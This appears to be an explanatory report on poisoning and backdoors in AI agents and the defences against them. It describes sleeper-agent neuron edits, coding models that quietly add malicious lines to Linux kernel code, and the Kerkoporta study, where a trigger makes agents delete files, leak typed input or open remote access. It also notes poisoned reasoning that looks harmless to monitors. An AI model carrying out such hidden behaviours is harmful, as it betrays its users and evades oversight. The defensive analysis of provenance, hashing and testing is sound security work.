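The closest thing to a real case of poisoned training data involves DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. 0DIN's *Poison in the Pipeline* claims that the model's training data included a public collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. One of the prompts then worked on the model without internet access, and the article attributes this solely to that training. But a jailbreak can work on a model that has never seen it. To show that the training data were responsible, researchers would need a second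 model trained without the collection, which outsiders could hardly produce. The claim also concerns using text to get past a model's content filters, not making an agent take a chosen action.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) demonstrates that editing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of the network, can turn a capable agent model into a "sleeper agent". This requires access to the weights but no poisoned data. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that Microsoft hasn't yet seen anyone use the technique in the wild. Microsoft also says that advanced AI agents can spot the edits.

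### Why the lack of reports is weak evidence

How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely a backdoor would be to come to light. Let p be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that some deployed agent has a planted backdoor. Let d be the chance that the public would have heard about it. Then

P(backdoor | no report) = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

For illustration, let's say p is 20%. If d is 90%, hearing nothing lowers the probability to about 2%. If d is 5%, the probability falls only to about 19%.

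There are good reasons to think d is low. In the pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned one. The trigger was a file path containing a company's name, so few people outside that company would ever set it off. The attacker could also leave the script that the agent downloads harmless for months, then rewrite it to do harm.

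A trigger can also be the project the code belongs to, rather than an odd word. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models that repair code correctly but add one extra line when the code comes from the Linux kernel. The models recognise the kernel from its file paths and coding style, so a reviewer has no secret word to search for. Training on other kernels and C projects taught the models not to add the line to those. With robots, an owner may mistake the attack for a fault, as with SilentDrift's near misses.

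Still, attackers may prefer other methods. 0DIN describes a delay of around six months before poisoned data would show up in new models, and the attacker can't be sure that any developer will use the data. A malicious software package, by contrast, can steal credentials the day someone installs it.

### Microsoft's work on coding agents

In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (November 2026) warned that poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month that measured this kind of attack in detail. The agents in these experiments read text and code, so the results don't directly cover image triggers.

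The attacker in *Kerkoporta* fine-tunes an open model and publishes it, which requires much more control than contributing data. The researchers used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, and about 2,400 recordings of correctly solved coding tasks. When the agent reads the trigger during its work, for example in a file, the model issues a command that deletes the user's files, leaks everything the user types at the command line, or opens the computer to a remote connection. The harness, the software that gives the model tools and carries out its commands, runs this command like any other.

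| Poisoned recordings per 100 clean ones | Success on tasks like those in training | Success in unfamiliar code projects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer (leaking commands only) | Above zero in some tests | 0% |
| 25 | 85.9% to 100% | 32.7% to 63.4% |
| 50 | 85.9% to 100% | 84.1% to 94.8% |

Even about 240 poisoned recordings did not produce a backdoor that worked in unfamiliar projects. Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 traces for their customer-service agent, but its test tasks were probably much closer to its training data. Low counts from other studies may therefore understate what an attacker needs when an agent's tasks differ from its training data.

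The poisoned recordings also trained the models to mention the trigger in their written reasoning. When the researchers removed those mentions, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. This reliance on written reasoning should help anyone who monitors it, but Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked completely harmless.

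Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary work, so the researchers added a short round of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. They report that this recovered most or all of the loss. That claim is fair for the smaller model, whose score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after poisoning and rose to 35.6% after the extra training. The final score is higher than the original, but the gain should not be attributed to the backdoor, because the original model had not received the extra training.

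The larger model recovered less well. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses real software problems from GitHub, it fell from 54.3% to 47.4% and ended at 47.3%. Its recovery looks better without the runs that hit the time limit (59.2%, 56.9% and 57.9%), but a user would notice the timeouts too. The backdoors hardly changed, though 12 to 22 training steps are a weak test of whether they would last.

In another experiment, the attack worked only if the harness offered one particular tool. When it did, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of tests on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger. Testing the model in a stripped-down harness without that tool would not have revealed the backdoor.

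Syros and colleagues recommend evaluating a model in the harness where it will run, checking its origin, screening its behaviour, running it in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and giving it only the tools it needs. Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't require knowing the trigger. For example, an agent without network access cannot leak data over the network. This helps less with a robot arm, which must be able to open its gripper to do its job.

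### Official guidance

In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common language. NIST corrected the file that April, mainly to fix author affiliations and image descriptions, and in June noted an error that it may correct in a future revision.

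The US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote *AI Data Security* (2025), which advises developers to use trusted sources, record where data came from, sign data sets and check them before use. It also suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from known compromised data. An honest supplier could still certify a data set with an undiscovered backdoor, because the certificate covers only data already known to be compromised.

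### Recording where data came from

A provenance record lists who supplied each example and what happened to it afterwards. The agencies recommend a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite. If someone finds a poisoned recording, the developer can use existing records to identify everything else from the same contributor, then retrain without that contributor's data. Banerjee, in an essay on protecting AI systems from tampering, points out that poisoned examples may leave no obvious traces in the finished model.

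An accurate provenance record can still fail to reveal the attacker. In the environment-poisoning attack from *Malice in Agentland*, the developer's own teacher agent produced the poisoned traces, so a record that listed only the teacher would make them look trustworthy. The record would also need to list every page and tool the teacher used. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, concludes more generally that provenance records, hashes and signatures improve transparency but don't by themselves establish that a system behaves safely.

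### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one bit of the file almost certainly changes the code. If the hash of a data set matches the one on record, the data have almost certainly not changed since that hash was recorded, but they could already have been poisoned by then.

It therefore matters when the hash is recorded. The smolVLA researchers made their poisoned episodes by editing existing recordings. If the robot's software had hashed each recording as it was made and stored the hashes somewhere safe, a check would have exposed the edits. It would not have exposed the poisoned demonstrations in GoBA, because people recorded those by steering the simulated robot, so the files were already poisoned when they were first saved.

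Developers also make legitimate changes to data, such as cropping pictures, and each one breaks the match. The agencies advise storing each altered version as a new entry and documenting the change. Otherwise, an attacker's tiny edits to a screenshot, like those in VIBMA, could pass as routine processing.

Hashes work on models too. They would catch the neuron edits that Microsoft describes if someone recorded the hash before the attacker changed the weights. They don't help if the model learned its backdoor in training, because the recorded hash would then match the poisoned weights.

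A hash protects against altered files only if someone checks the files against it. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw called Plugin4Shell in four major coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Plugin marketplaces used a hash to pin each plugin to a reviewed version. The agents requested that version but never checked that the files they received matched it.

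A digital signature ties a data set's hash to whoever approved the data, because only someone with the signer's secret key can produce the signature. The agencies advise that the person who makes a revision should sign it. This stops an outsider from swapping the file along the way, but it doesn't stop a dishonest contributor or someone who has stolen the key.

### Reviewing contributors and holding back new data

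Developers can check who their contributors are and limit how much data each one supplies. A limit helps most against attacks that need a lot of data, as *Kerkoporta* did, and much less when three robot episodes are enough. An attacker could also get around it by opening several accounts. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes a text backdoor that needs as few as 90 examples, which could slip into a crowdsourced data set without triggering volume-based alarms. It advises companies to ask model suppliers how they control their data sources and check for poisoned data.

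Quarantine means keeping new data out of training for a while, so that the developer has time to run statistical filters and inspect the examples, and others have time to report a hijacked account or a vandalised web page. Waiting alone doesn't help, because a poisoned recording will still look ordinary after three months if nobody is looking for the trigger.

### Training with and without a suspect source

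A developer can also test quarantined data by training one model with the new source and another without it, keeping everything else the same, and comparing what they do. If the attacker's behaviour appears only in the first model, the source is probably responsible.

The smolVLA experiment shows why an unpoisoned model is needed for comparison. The trigger word made that model fail more often too, so without it the researchers could have attributed the word's whole effect to the poisoning.

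It is hard to know what to test, because both models will behave normally if none of the test inputs contain the trigger. One option is to test them on the suspect examples themselves, since most poisoned examples contain the trigger. The model trained without the source should choose an ordinary action where the other chooses the attacker's. Legitimate examples of a new task would also make the models' actions differ, so a person would have to review the differences. This test would probably miss VIBMA, whose trigger never appears in the training data.

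At low poisoning rates, some of the models trained in DropVLA never learned the trigger word, so a developer who trained only a single pair of models could also easily have cleared a poisoned source by chance. Training each model several times would be safer but cost more.

Once the trigger is known, finding the source takes much less work. Suppose one of the 481 data sets in the LeRobot community collection contains the poison. Leaving out each in turn would take up to 481 training runs. Training on half of the data sets, checking for the backdoor, and repeating the process with the half that contains the poison would take about nine, because 2⁹ is 512. This assumes that the backdoor forms reliably and that the poison comes from only one source. If two contributors had each supplied enough poison to create the backdoor, removing either one's data would leave it in place, and a developer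 who left out one source at a time would wrongly conclude that both were harmless.
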